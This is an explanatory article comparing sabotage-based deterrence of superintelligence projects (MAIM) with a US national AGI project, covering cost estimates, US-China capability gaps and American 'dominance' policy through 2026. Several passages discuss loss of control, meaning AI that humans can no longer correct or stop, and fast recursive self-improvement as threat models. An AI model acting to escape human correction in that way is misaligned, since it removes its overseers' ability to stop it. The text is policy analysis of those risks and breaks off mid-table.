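# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction versus a National AGI Project: Restraint by Threat and the Pursuit of AI Dominance

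## Background: two strategies for a world close to superintelligence

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed way for great powers to keep one another from building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that seeks a monopoly on such a system, and accepts that its rivals make the same threat against its own projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) set out the idea in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

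The main opposing view is that the United States should build superintelligence first, through a government programme or through its companies, and by a wide enough margin to set terms for everyone else. In its simplest form, the disagreement is over whether a state that believes a rival may soon build superintelligence should threaten to stop the rival and accept the same limit itself, or try to build it first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that rivals might not wait and see because a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can then undermine their security, or loses control of it and endangers every state, including itself.

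Supporters of both strategies assume that superintelligence is feasible and fairly near, and that it would give whoever holds it a decisive advantage. Someone who doubts this has little reason to support attacking a data centre to prevent it, and only slightly more reason to support a crash programme to build it.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than that, though researchers set the threshold differently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes systems that substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities. This test may be more useful to a defence ministry, since a system could transform weapons research and code-breaking while remaining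 ordinary at other things.

The most important route to superintelligence in this debate is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully automated AI research in which AI systems design their successors in a fast loop. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times a human's pace, copied 10,000 times. In principle, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. Even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year, so their argument doesn't depend on a millionfold gain. They do not use the term for the AI-assisted research that companies do now.

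Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It could happen gradually, as armies and firms grow too dependent on automation to turn it off; deliberately, if somebody releases a dangerous system; or accidentally, if a recursion advances faster than its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues think it highly likely if anyone runs a recursion at full speed. Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic and regard it as the default outcome of any superintelligence built in the near term.

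A strategic monopoly is sole possession of AI so powerful that even nuclear-armed rivals cannot resist its owner. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries in most contests but leaves their nuclear deterrent intact. A cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's power and water systems would fall under subnuclear dominance, because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. A monopoly requires a way to neutralize those missiles, such as sensors that reveal submarines at sea, a means of finding every mobile launcher, or a defence that stops a retaliatory strike. It is an open question whether even a superintelligence could deliver these, and much of the argument over MAIM depends on what governments come to believe about it.

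### Deterrence, prevention and mutual vulnerability

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, for example by hardening a bunker. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation even if the attack succeeds, for example from a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. MAIM applies the same logic to a research project instead of an attack. It relies mostly on denial, because the would-be monopolist expects rivals to ruin the training run before it yields anything. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for punishment, through threats against assets unrelated to AI. The defender of a national project can use both methods to deter sabotage, by fortifying the data centres or by promising to retaliate against anyone who attacks them.

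A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a preemptive attack answers one believed to be imminent. The usual example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, and the usual example of prevention is its bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Governments have generally found preemption easier to justify. Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes write "preemptive", but the sabotage they describe is preventive, since it would hit a project that has not yet harmed anyone. They cite two Cold War precedents for this kind of thinking, neither of which led to an attack: Bertrand Russell's proposal of preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme.

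MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear powers can absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker, so neither gains by striking first. This works only while both sides stay vulnerable. If one side built a missile defence good enough to stop whatever remained of the other's arsenal after a surprise attack, it could attack and survive. The other side, seeing the defence go up, would have reason to build many more missiles or even to strike before the work was finished. A missile defence can therefore make war more likely. For this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to limit their missile defences to two sites each, and they cut the limit to one in 1974. The United States left the treaty in 2002, which shows that a state can reverse a policy of staying vulnerable.

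Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to remain similarly vulnerable, through formal understandings not to fortify their largest data centres. They see this as an addition to nuclear deterrence. The analogy with MAD is loose in one important respect, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while a maiming attack would rest on a judgement about what a rival's AI project will become.

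### Four strategies

*Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts its proposal with three others. One of these, the hands-off strategy, puts no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Hendrycks and colleagues describe its proponents as opposing export controls and mandatory testing, and as wanting American companies to keep releasing the weights of advanced models (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them copy and run the model). The objection is that terrorists and hostile states would get the same systems. Few people hold every part of this position, and the description reads more like a composite of opponents' views than a programme anyone has proposed.

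The moratorium strategy would halt AI development, immediately or when tests detect a hazardous capability such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that great powers would comply, because armed forces want those capabilities and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped.

Under the monopoly strategy, a single project would secure advanced AI for one owner. The project could be an international consortium, but an American Manhattan Project for AI has more political support, and a congressional commission recommended one in 2024. The original Manhattan Project was the secret US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Hendrycks and colleagues put its cost at 0.4% of American GDP. They object to a successor because China would notice it and respond.

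Hendrycks and colleagues' own multipolar strategy has three parts: deterrence through MAIM, nonproliferation to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists and rogue states, and competitiveness, which includes making AI chips at home and adopting AI-enabled weapons. A state that follows this strategy keeps competing hard and gives up only the attempt at monopoly. They hope the standoff buys time for inspection and verification, and do not intend it to last for decades.

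The classification does not cover American practice, which is neither hands-off nor a monopoly: private companies do the work, Washington restricts chip exports, and no central project exists. Barnett and Scher's Light-Touch scenario is a closer fit. They also replace the voluntary moratorium with a Halt that rests on an "Off Switch", the technical and legal machinery to monitor AI development and enforce a stop. They therefore treat the complaint about verification as a problem to work on. They then rate each scenario for four dangers, including "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

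| Scenario in Barnett and Scher | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage (similar to MAIM) | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt, and should be read with that in mind. They rate the risk of war as equally high under a national project and under the threat of sabotage. If they are right, MAIM's advantages over a national project are slower development and a smaller chance of permanent domination, and it would be a mistake to recommend it as the peaceful option.

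### Where AI stands in December 2026

Private American companies build the strongest models, Chinese companies follow some months behind, and AI does a growing share of AI research. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best model with public weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, although the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Outsiders cannot check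 much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A doubled pace with people still in charge is progress towards an intelligence recursion, though still some way short of one.

Estimates of the gap between the two countries vary with how it is measured. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 through 2025, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, it puts the average gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones at four months, though this is a slightly different comparison. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In cyber skills,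 which bear directly on sabotage, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for recent open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between top American and Chinese models closed "almost completely" in 2025. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because two models can score within a few points of each other even if one came out half a year earlier.

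An average also hides how models differ on the hardest tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how well models developed attacks for 41 software flaws. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

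The size of the gap also depends partly on the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that some Chinese capability comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American laboratories slowed down or guarded their models better, China's progress would change too. There are early signs of this. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that better safeguards against distillation have helped to delay the next flagship model of the Chinese company Z.AI. Moonshot now brings out a major release about every six months. It expects that interval to at least double if it can no longer use computing power abroad, which a US rule that took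 effect on 19 November aims to restrict.

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a recursion would start with those models. A three-month lead is small at today's pace, but at the tenfold speed that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, the leader would make two and a half years' worth of today's progress in that time.

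### What "dominance" can mean

American officials and commentators often speak of AI "dominance", a word that covers aims a rival would regard very differently. It can mean market leadership, with American models and chips in use around the world. It can also mean a sustained technical lead of some months, or military superiority that doesn't extend to the nuclear balance. At its most ambitious, it means a strategic monopoly.

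Hendrycks and colleagues argue for sabotage to prevent a strategic monopoly. They could hardly hold that every American advantage justifies an attack, since they also recommend a strong domestic chip industry and AI-enabled forces. But at one point they write more loosely that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which would make military superiority, and perhaps a long technical lead, grounds for a maiming attack. The threshold must lie somewhere between a few months' lead and a monopoly, and they leave states to define it and signal it to each other.

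Outsiders will find it hard to distinguish a commercial AI project from a government's pursuit of a monopoly. A company that automates its research to sell a better product needs much the same data centres, chips and staff, and its managers may not know in advance how far the automation will go.

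## What a national AGI project would consist of

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the advisory firm Gladstone AI, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before the idea reached a wider public in June 2024. That month, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling very capable AI at OpenAI and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. Axios (2024) warned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that the essay relies on "lots of speculation and projection". The essay is still the fullest early description of what a national project might contain, and enough time has passed to check some of its forecasts.

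### Aschenbrenner's Project

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *IV. The Project*, presents a government takeover of AGI development mainly as a prediction. He expects Washington to ignore AGI for too long and then move very fast, as it did in March 2020, when Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks of officials playing down the pandemic. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort didn't begin until December 1941.

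He also thinks the takeover would be right, mainly because he doesn't trust a start-up with what would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence. A chief executive in sole command of a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Competing companies might also rush through an intelligence recursion when they should stop to check their systems, whereas a single project could "spend some of our lead" on safety. Ordinary regulation seems to him too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. He thinks security alone could justify the project.

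In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner calls the national effort "The Project". He thinks it would probably be a joint venture of AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government, and would work with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the venture would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members would join in a pact modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb. Other countries would get a looser offer of shared benefits. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies would sell civilian versions, much as Boeing used what it had learned from military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

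His claim that a lead of months could be decisive depends on the speed of automated research. He imagines a hundred million AI systems making a decade of AI progress in a year. The superintelligence they produce would then compress a century of technological progress into a few years. If "a few" means five, technology would advance 20 times as fast as before, and a country six months behind would be missing what used to be ten years of progress. He expects the whole American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s.

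Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up well. He expected AI to outdo people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and on most well-defined problems it now does. He expected AI agents to begin automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI assistance, which suggests that this automation is on schedule or early. His dates for recursive self-improvement (2028 or 2029) and superintelligence (2030) are still ahead.

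Aschenbrenner's political forecast has been less accurate so far. He expected Washington to start asking in 2026 or 2027 whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and a congressional commission recommended one only five months after his essay appeared. But as of December 2026, the laboratories remain separate private companies. The closest thing to a takeover has been President Trump's interest in government stakes in AI companies, which *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported in June. Trump said he wanted the public to share in the profits, and owning shares would not necessarily give the government control over what a company trains. In October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) was still calling for nationalisation, on the grounds that oligarchs should not own a weapon of mass destruction. Aschenbrenner thought the project could start as late as 2028,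 so he could still be right.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds his premises believable, including his technical forecasts and the military importance of AGI, but disputes that a state takeover follows from them. The history of the bomb is a weak guide here because there was no profitable atomic industry for the government to displace in 1941. Today the government would have to take over or merge some of the country's most valuable companies, and it can buy much of what it wants from them instead.

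### Three ways to organise it

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a retrospective on the essay, describes the plan as the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner himself writes that literal nationalisation is possible but unnecessary. The difference matters to a rival because "national project" can refer to at least three arrangements, in which different parties hold the model weights.

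| Form | Who holds the weights | Who decides | What a rival would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government laboratory | The government | The president, through a programme director | A few large sites with an obvious purpose |
| Consortium under government direction | The joint venture, with the government controlling access | Officials, with company managers running the daily work | A merger, new laws and budgets, pooled data centres |
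| Private laboratories with public contracts, energy and protection | Each company | Company executives, within the law and their contracts | Several commercial projects that look much like today's |

A single government laboratory would most closely resemble the original Manhattan Project. It would have the clearest chain of command and would end competition between American developers. However, the government would have to recruit researchers from companies that pay far more than it does, and it would lose the benefit of several teams trying different ideas. Secrecy would also be harder than in 1942. The government hid the Manhattan Project even from the vice president, although Soviet spies found out about it. Today, satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, and people would notice if several hundred well-known researchers left their jobs.

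Aschenbrenner prefers the consortium. He leaves the details for later, including who would own the weights, but points out that American companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may not possess a finished one. By that standard, his joint venture would be unusually private. He suggests that the Senate confirm its senior officials. *AGI and World Government*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, goes further. It argues that if the first AGI project might end up governing the world, a coalition of democracies should run it, with fixed votes for each member and an expiry date for the arrangement.

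Under the third arrangement, companies would keep their models and the state would help with power plants, contracts and counter-intelligence. This is the smallest step from current practice and the most acceptable to opponents of central control, such as Adam Thierer. He argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for the state to manage or own it. The government would have the least say over when a company starts or stops a recursion. A rival might find this version less alarming, but it would have to watch several companies instead of one project.

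Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several and finds that most considerations could favour either. Pooling Western chips could widen the lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down later. But a government that had centralised the work to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, however large its lead. A single project would probably protect model weights better, but China would probably also try harder to steal them. Centralising could also provoke China into slowing the United States by other means, such as blockading Taiwan. Forethought tentatively guesses that one project would be worse, because it would concentrate too much power.

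Aschenbrenner would answer that American institutions have kept the army, which could already seize power, under control for more than two centuries. Part of that protection comes from people, such as the generals he mentions who refuse illegal orders. He worries about chief executives because automation would let them act without their employees' cooperation, but a president in command of a superintelligence would also need fewer generals. His case for a public chain of command would be stronger if he explained how courts and legislators could still restrain the government once it depended on fewer people.

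### Size and cost

In a $30 trillion economy, the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP would be $120 billion a year. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, puts it at $122 billion and gives 0.4% as the peak, so an average year cost less. It puts the Apollo programme's peak at 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion. Aschenbrenner puts Apollo at only 0.4%, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so the comparison with Apollo is less certain.

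Private spending has already passed all of these amounts. At the end of October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion over the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This is about six times the Manhattan Project's share of the economy. Each company expected to spend more than $120 billion, from Meta's $135 billion to $145 billion up to Amazon's $220 billion. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of a year of the Manhattan Project in less than eight weeks and could pay for Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster in about 14 months.

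The comparison somewhat overstates what the companies spend on developing AGI. Their capital spending also covers warehouses, ordinary cloud services and data centres abroad, and they use many of their AI chips to answer customers' requests instead of training new models. Private funding can also run out, whereas a government could keep paying through a market crash. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reported that the companies' total spending had nearly tripled in two years and that investors want to know when it will start to earn a return. Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues had good reason to write in 2025 that companies were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects".

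In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a national project with such sums could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the largest run at the time of their estimate and 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They assumed that the government would start the project and that it would have ample political support, consolidate private computing power, and spend about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks.

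They reached this order of magnitude in two ways. The first started from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% spent on hardware. They assumed that a dollar would buy 30% more computing each year, that the run would last 100 days, that the chips would do useful work at 40% of their maximum rate, and that lower-precision arithmetic would double their speed. This gave 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second extended the trend in Nvidia's American sales and assumed that the project could gather most of the resulting chips. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023) and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

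The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho didn't expect this to be the main obstacle, since developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers', to speed up construction or take power from nearby plants. They were less confident about how long the project would take, because engineers usually test a much larger training run at intermediate sizes first, and more money can't make all of those tests run at the same time. A war over Taiwan, which might itself prompt a national project, could also cut off the supply of chips.

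Berg and Ho estimated what is physically possible and don't predict that anyone will do it. They calculated that a national project would bring forward the growth of computing power by about two years. Consolidation alone accounts for about one of those years, because pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. That part of the estimate holds up better today, because four companies now spend roughly three times the annual budget in the first calculation, and another $120 billion of public money would add comparatively little. Microsoft recently cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which suggests that some of the limits are physical. A government can force companies to pool their chips and can speed up power plant construction, but the pooled chips would no longer serve the customers who now pay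 for them.

### From a better model to power over rivals

A large training run helps a dominance strategy only if it leads to power over other countries. In Aschenbrenner's argument, the project first gains a lead in AI and uses it to automate research and pull further ahead. It then turns the research into weapons or wealth, which it uses to make rivals comply.

The first two steps depend on the size of the gap. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically bring supremacy, because no single threshold separates superintelligence from what comes before it. If Chinese systems always stay nearly as good, China keeps its position. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) questions whether any lead lasts, and reports that the most popular model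 among users of the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. That is good evidence about the market for released models, but little evidence about a project that keeps its best model private and uses it to build the next one, which is the case Aschenbrenner has in mind.

Turning a technical lead into power may be harder. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI arrives but finds that the country that builds it would not automatically dominate. AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. The report identifies five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and political upheaval. The last two could easily leave the leader weaker. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated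 Than You Think* (Kahl and Mitre, 2025) describes separate races to invent AI, bring it into the armed forces and spread it through the economy. A country could win the first and lose the others. An article in Lawfare notes that AI products have few network effects, meaning that they gain little usefulness as more people join, so the first company to market can't count on staying ahead.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Andrew Lohn expects AI to give a decisive advantage in some activities, but fewer than enthusiasts imagine, because adversaries adapt and other bottlenecks remain. A superintelligence could design a better missile defence in a week, for instance, but factories would still have to build the interceptors. Lohn adds that even a decisive advantage is not enough without a "theory of victory", an account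 of how the advantage leads to success despite the opponent's efforts to prevent it.

The report sorts these theories into six categories, which include dominance, denial and cooperation. Dominance means the stronger side can impose its will and the weaker side has little recourse. Against a nuclear power, this requires a strategic monopoly, so every step in Aschenbrenner's sequence has to work, and the lead has to last until the new weapons are in service. Denial means preventing an adversary from achieving its goals, as the United States tries to do with export controls. Denial requires a much smaller lead. A few months' advantage in finding and repairing software flaws could blunt a cyberattack, and private laboratories with government contracts could provide that advantage. Cooperation means sharing the supply chain and the rewards among partners. Aschenbrenner's democratic coalition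 does this to some extent, but it would be difficult to extend the same approach to Beijing through a secret project built to outrun China.

Other military theories of victory involve putting pressure on an opponent who can still fight. NSI's *U.S. Military Theories of Victory*, a summary of a talk on war with China, lists devaluing, brinkmanship and cost imposition alongside dominance and denial. Devaluing reduces what the opponent stands to gain. For example, more American chip factories would make Taiwan's a less valuable prize, and building them doesn't require superintelligence. Brinkmanship exploits both sides' fear of escalation, and a better AI model would help little while the rival's missiles can still reach American cities. Cost imposition could use AI-enabled cyberweapons to do heavy damage, but a nuclear-armed victim could do heavy damage in return.

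Only dominance clearly requires the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner wants the Project to deliver. Lohn also considers dominance the main US approach to AI so far.

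## American dominance language from the 2024 commission to the Genesis Mission

Lohn's view that dominance is the main American approach to AI fits the wording of official documents better than their contents. Between November 2024 and December 2026, a congressional commission, the White House, the Energy Department and the Pentagon all described AI as a contest the United States had to win. Only the commission asked for a project to build AGI. The others used "dominance" mainly for aims that don't require such a project, such as selling American AI abroad, removing regulations or speeding up scientific research.

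### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report every year on what trade with China means for national security. The commission can advise lawmakers but can't spend money or make law. On 19 November 2024 it published 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, the first was for Congress to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to obtain AGI.

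The commissioners proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, which is a poor basis for a company to build a large data centre. The commissioners also proposed that the Pentagon give AI projects a "DX" rating, the highest priority a defence order can have. A supplier must fill a DX-rated order before any other, so an AI project could get chips or electrical equipment ahead of commercial customers. The rating doesn't fund these orders, however, and the commissioners proposed no budget.

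They also left the goal unclear. The Washington Times (2024) quoted their definition of AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part is the usual meaning of AGI, but the second comes close to superintelligence. A system that only matched an average professional would meet the first part but not the second, so Congress could not have known when the project was finished. A rival would also want to know which one the United States was building, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve sabotage for attempts to monopolise superintelligence.

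Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that he had suggested the idea to his colleagues. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, defended it in the press, arguing that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

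The commission's report contained little to support that claim. It mentions AGI only a handful of times in nearly 800 pages, always when discussing its recommendation to build it. The commissioners described the two countries as "neck and neck", according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but they were comparing critical and emerging technologies in general. Critics pointed instead to China's 2017 national AI plan, which aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and to build an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Those targets suggest industrial policy more than a crash programme. Critics also found elementary errors, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. They compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in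 long-range missiles although the United States was well ahead.

Some of this criticism is weaker than it looks. A plan from 2017 can't show what Chinese leaders privately intended in 2024, and getting a product name wrong doesn't invalidate an argument about the balance of power. Two months after the report came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which suggested that Chinese developers were closer to the frontier than many Americans had assumed. R1 was evidence of Chinese engineers' ability, but it did not show that the Chinese state had decided to race for AGI.

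Kuiken's own case did not depend on such evidence. He told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than expected. This is a reasonable precaution in military planning, but no sign of Chinese restraint could count against it, and planners in Beijing could assume the same of American laboratories.

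Some press coverage also made the commission's advice look more official than it was. The Decoder's headline attributed the push to Congress itself, and Valverde (2024), in *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development*, reported that Congress was considering such a programme. Congress has not created one in the two years since.

### Dominance without AGI

In January 2025, President Trump signed the first major AI order of his second term, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The title refers to leadership, but the order's stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump seems to have used the two words interchangeably. In practice, the order was about deregulation. The House Republican Policy Committee summarises it as revoking or revising Biden administration rules that placed burdensome requirements on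 developing and using AI. The order did not set up or fund a project to build AGI.

A month later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright brought the atomic bomb back into the discussion when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recalls in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. He was visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which began as part of the Manhattan Project. His department runs the national laboratories that grew out of that project, so the comparison also supported its claim to a leading role in AI.

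The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Dominance here mostly means market leadership. The House Republican Policy Committee lists the plan's three aims as faster innovation, more American infrastructure, and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security. The plan contains dozens of measures for different agencies but no central programme to build AGI. It also aims to get allies to buy American chips and models, whereas a government that wanted sole possession of the most powerful AI would have to be much more careful about its exports.

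Trump came closest to the commission's language on 24 November 2025, when he signed the White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It describes "a race for global technology dominance" and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The effort is meant to apply AI to scientific discovery, and officials must look for opportunities to collaborate with scientists abroad. The order creates a programme but cannot fund it, because only Congress can appropriate money, and several of its instructions apply only "subject to available appropriations".

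By then the commission had moved on to other subjects. Its 2025 report made 28 recommendations, and its special studies covered manufacturing innovation, energy and competition in space, according to a Chinese-language summary in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

### Military AI, a new name and Chinese competition in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force and American dominance in military AI. Of all these documents, it uses "dominance" in the sense closest to the military one. It starts seven "pace-setting projects", which include AI for battle management, better simulations and access to commercial AI models for the department's staff. The projects are meant to bring AI into the armed forces quickly, and they rely largely on private companies to build the models. They could give the United States an advantage in a conventional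 war, but they would not by themselves remove China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). It followed a meeting with technology executives, who signed a separate accord, Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

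This change is about labels and does not commit the government to building anything. Trump said on 4 December that AI is "not artificial, it's super", and that it might sometimes be "too super" and needed some care. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that he has called people who don't use the new term "the enemy", although some of his own agencies still write "AI". Giella also quotes Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, using the word in its technical sense. Wang warned that it is hard to imagine humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Since September, an American official who promises superintelligence may therefore mean either a system that could threaten every other state or a program that helps design enzymes. Anyone looking for signs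 of a bid for monopoly will have to examine budgets, data centres and contracts rather than the wording of federal documents.

The commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026. Randall Schriver and Kuiken, the two commissioners who had defended the AGI project to Axios, are now the commission's chair and vice chair. Yet Radio Free Asia's summary of the report's 30 recommendations includes no AGI project. The commissioners want independent security reviews and time-limited permits before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models for sensitive purposes, such as running critical infrastructure. They also want companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales won't take manufacturing capacity, memory or packaging away from American customers. This condition suggests they expect some of these exports to continue.

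Less than two years after proposing the AGI project, Kuiken had also shifted his focus from a race to build one decisive system to competition over the data needed for many ordinary ones. In August 2026 he told Reuters that the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy, including a study of how the government could treat data as an economic asset. He was worried that China collects industrial data that nobody can gather from the internet, including data useful for training robots. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), relayed the interview and called the commission hawkish.

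Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committees published a joint report. They found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The committees compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012. The goal here is market share. Publishing more American open-weight models would spread American AI but give up exclusive control of those models, because anyone can copy them.

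The table gives a short answer for each document. "Leadership" covers markets and technical standing, and "dominance" includes the ability to set terms for rivals.

| Document | Leadership, dominance or monopoly? | AGI or superintelligence? | A project with money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2024 | Dominance, through being first to AGI | AGI, loosely defined | Asks for both |
| Order on AI leadership, January 2025 | Both words, mainly through deregulation | No | No |
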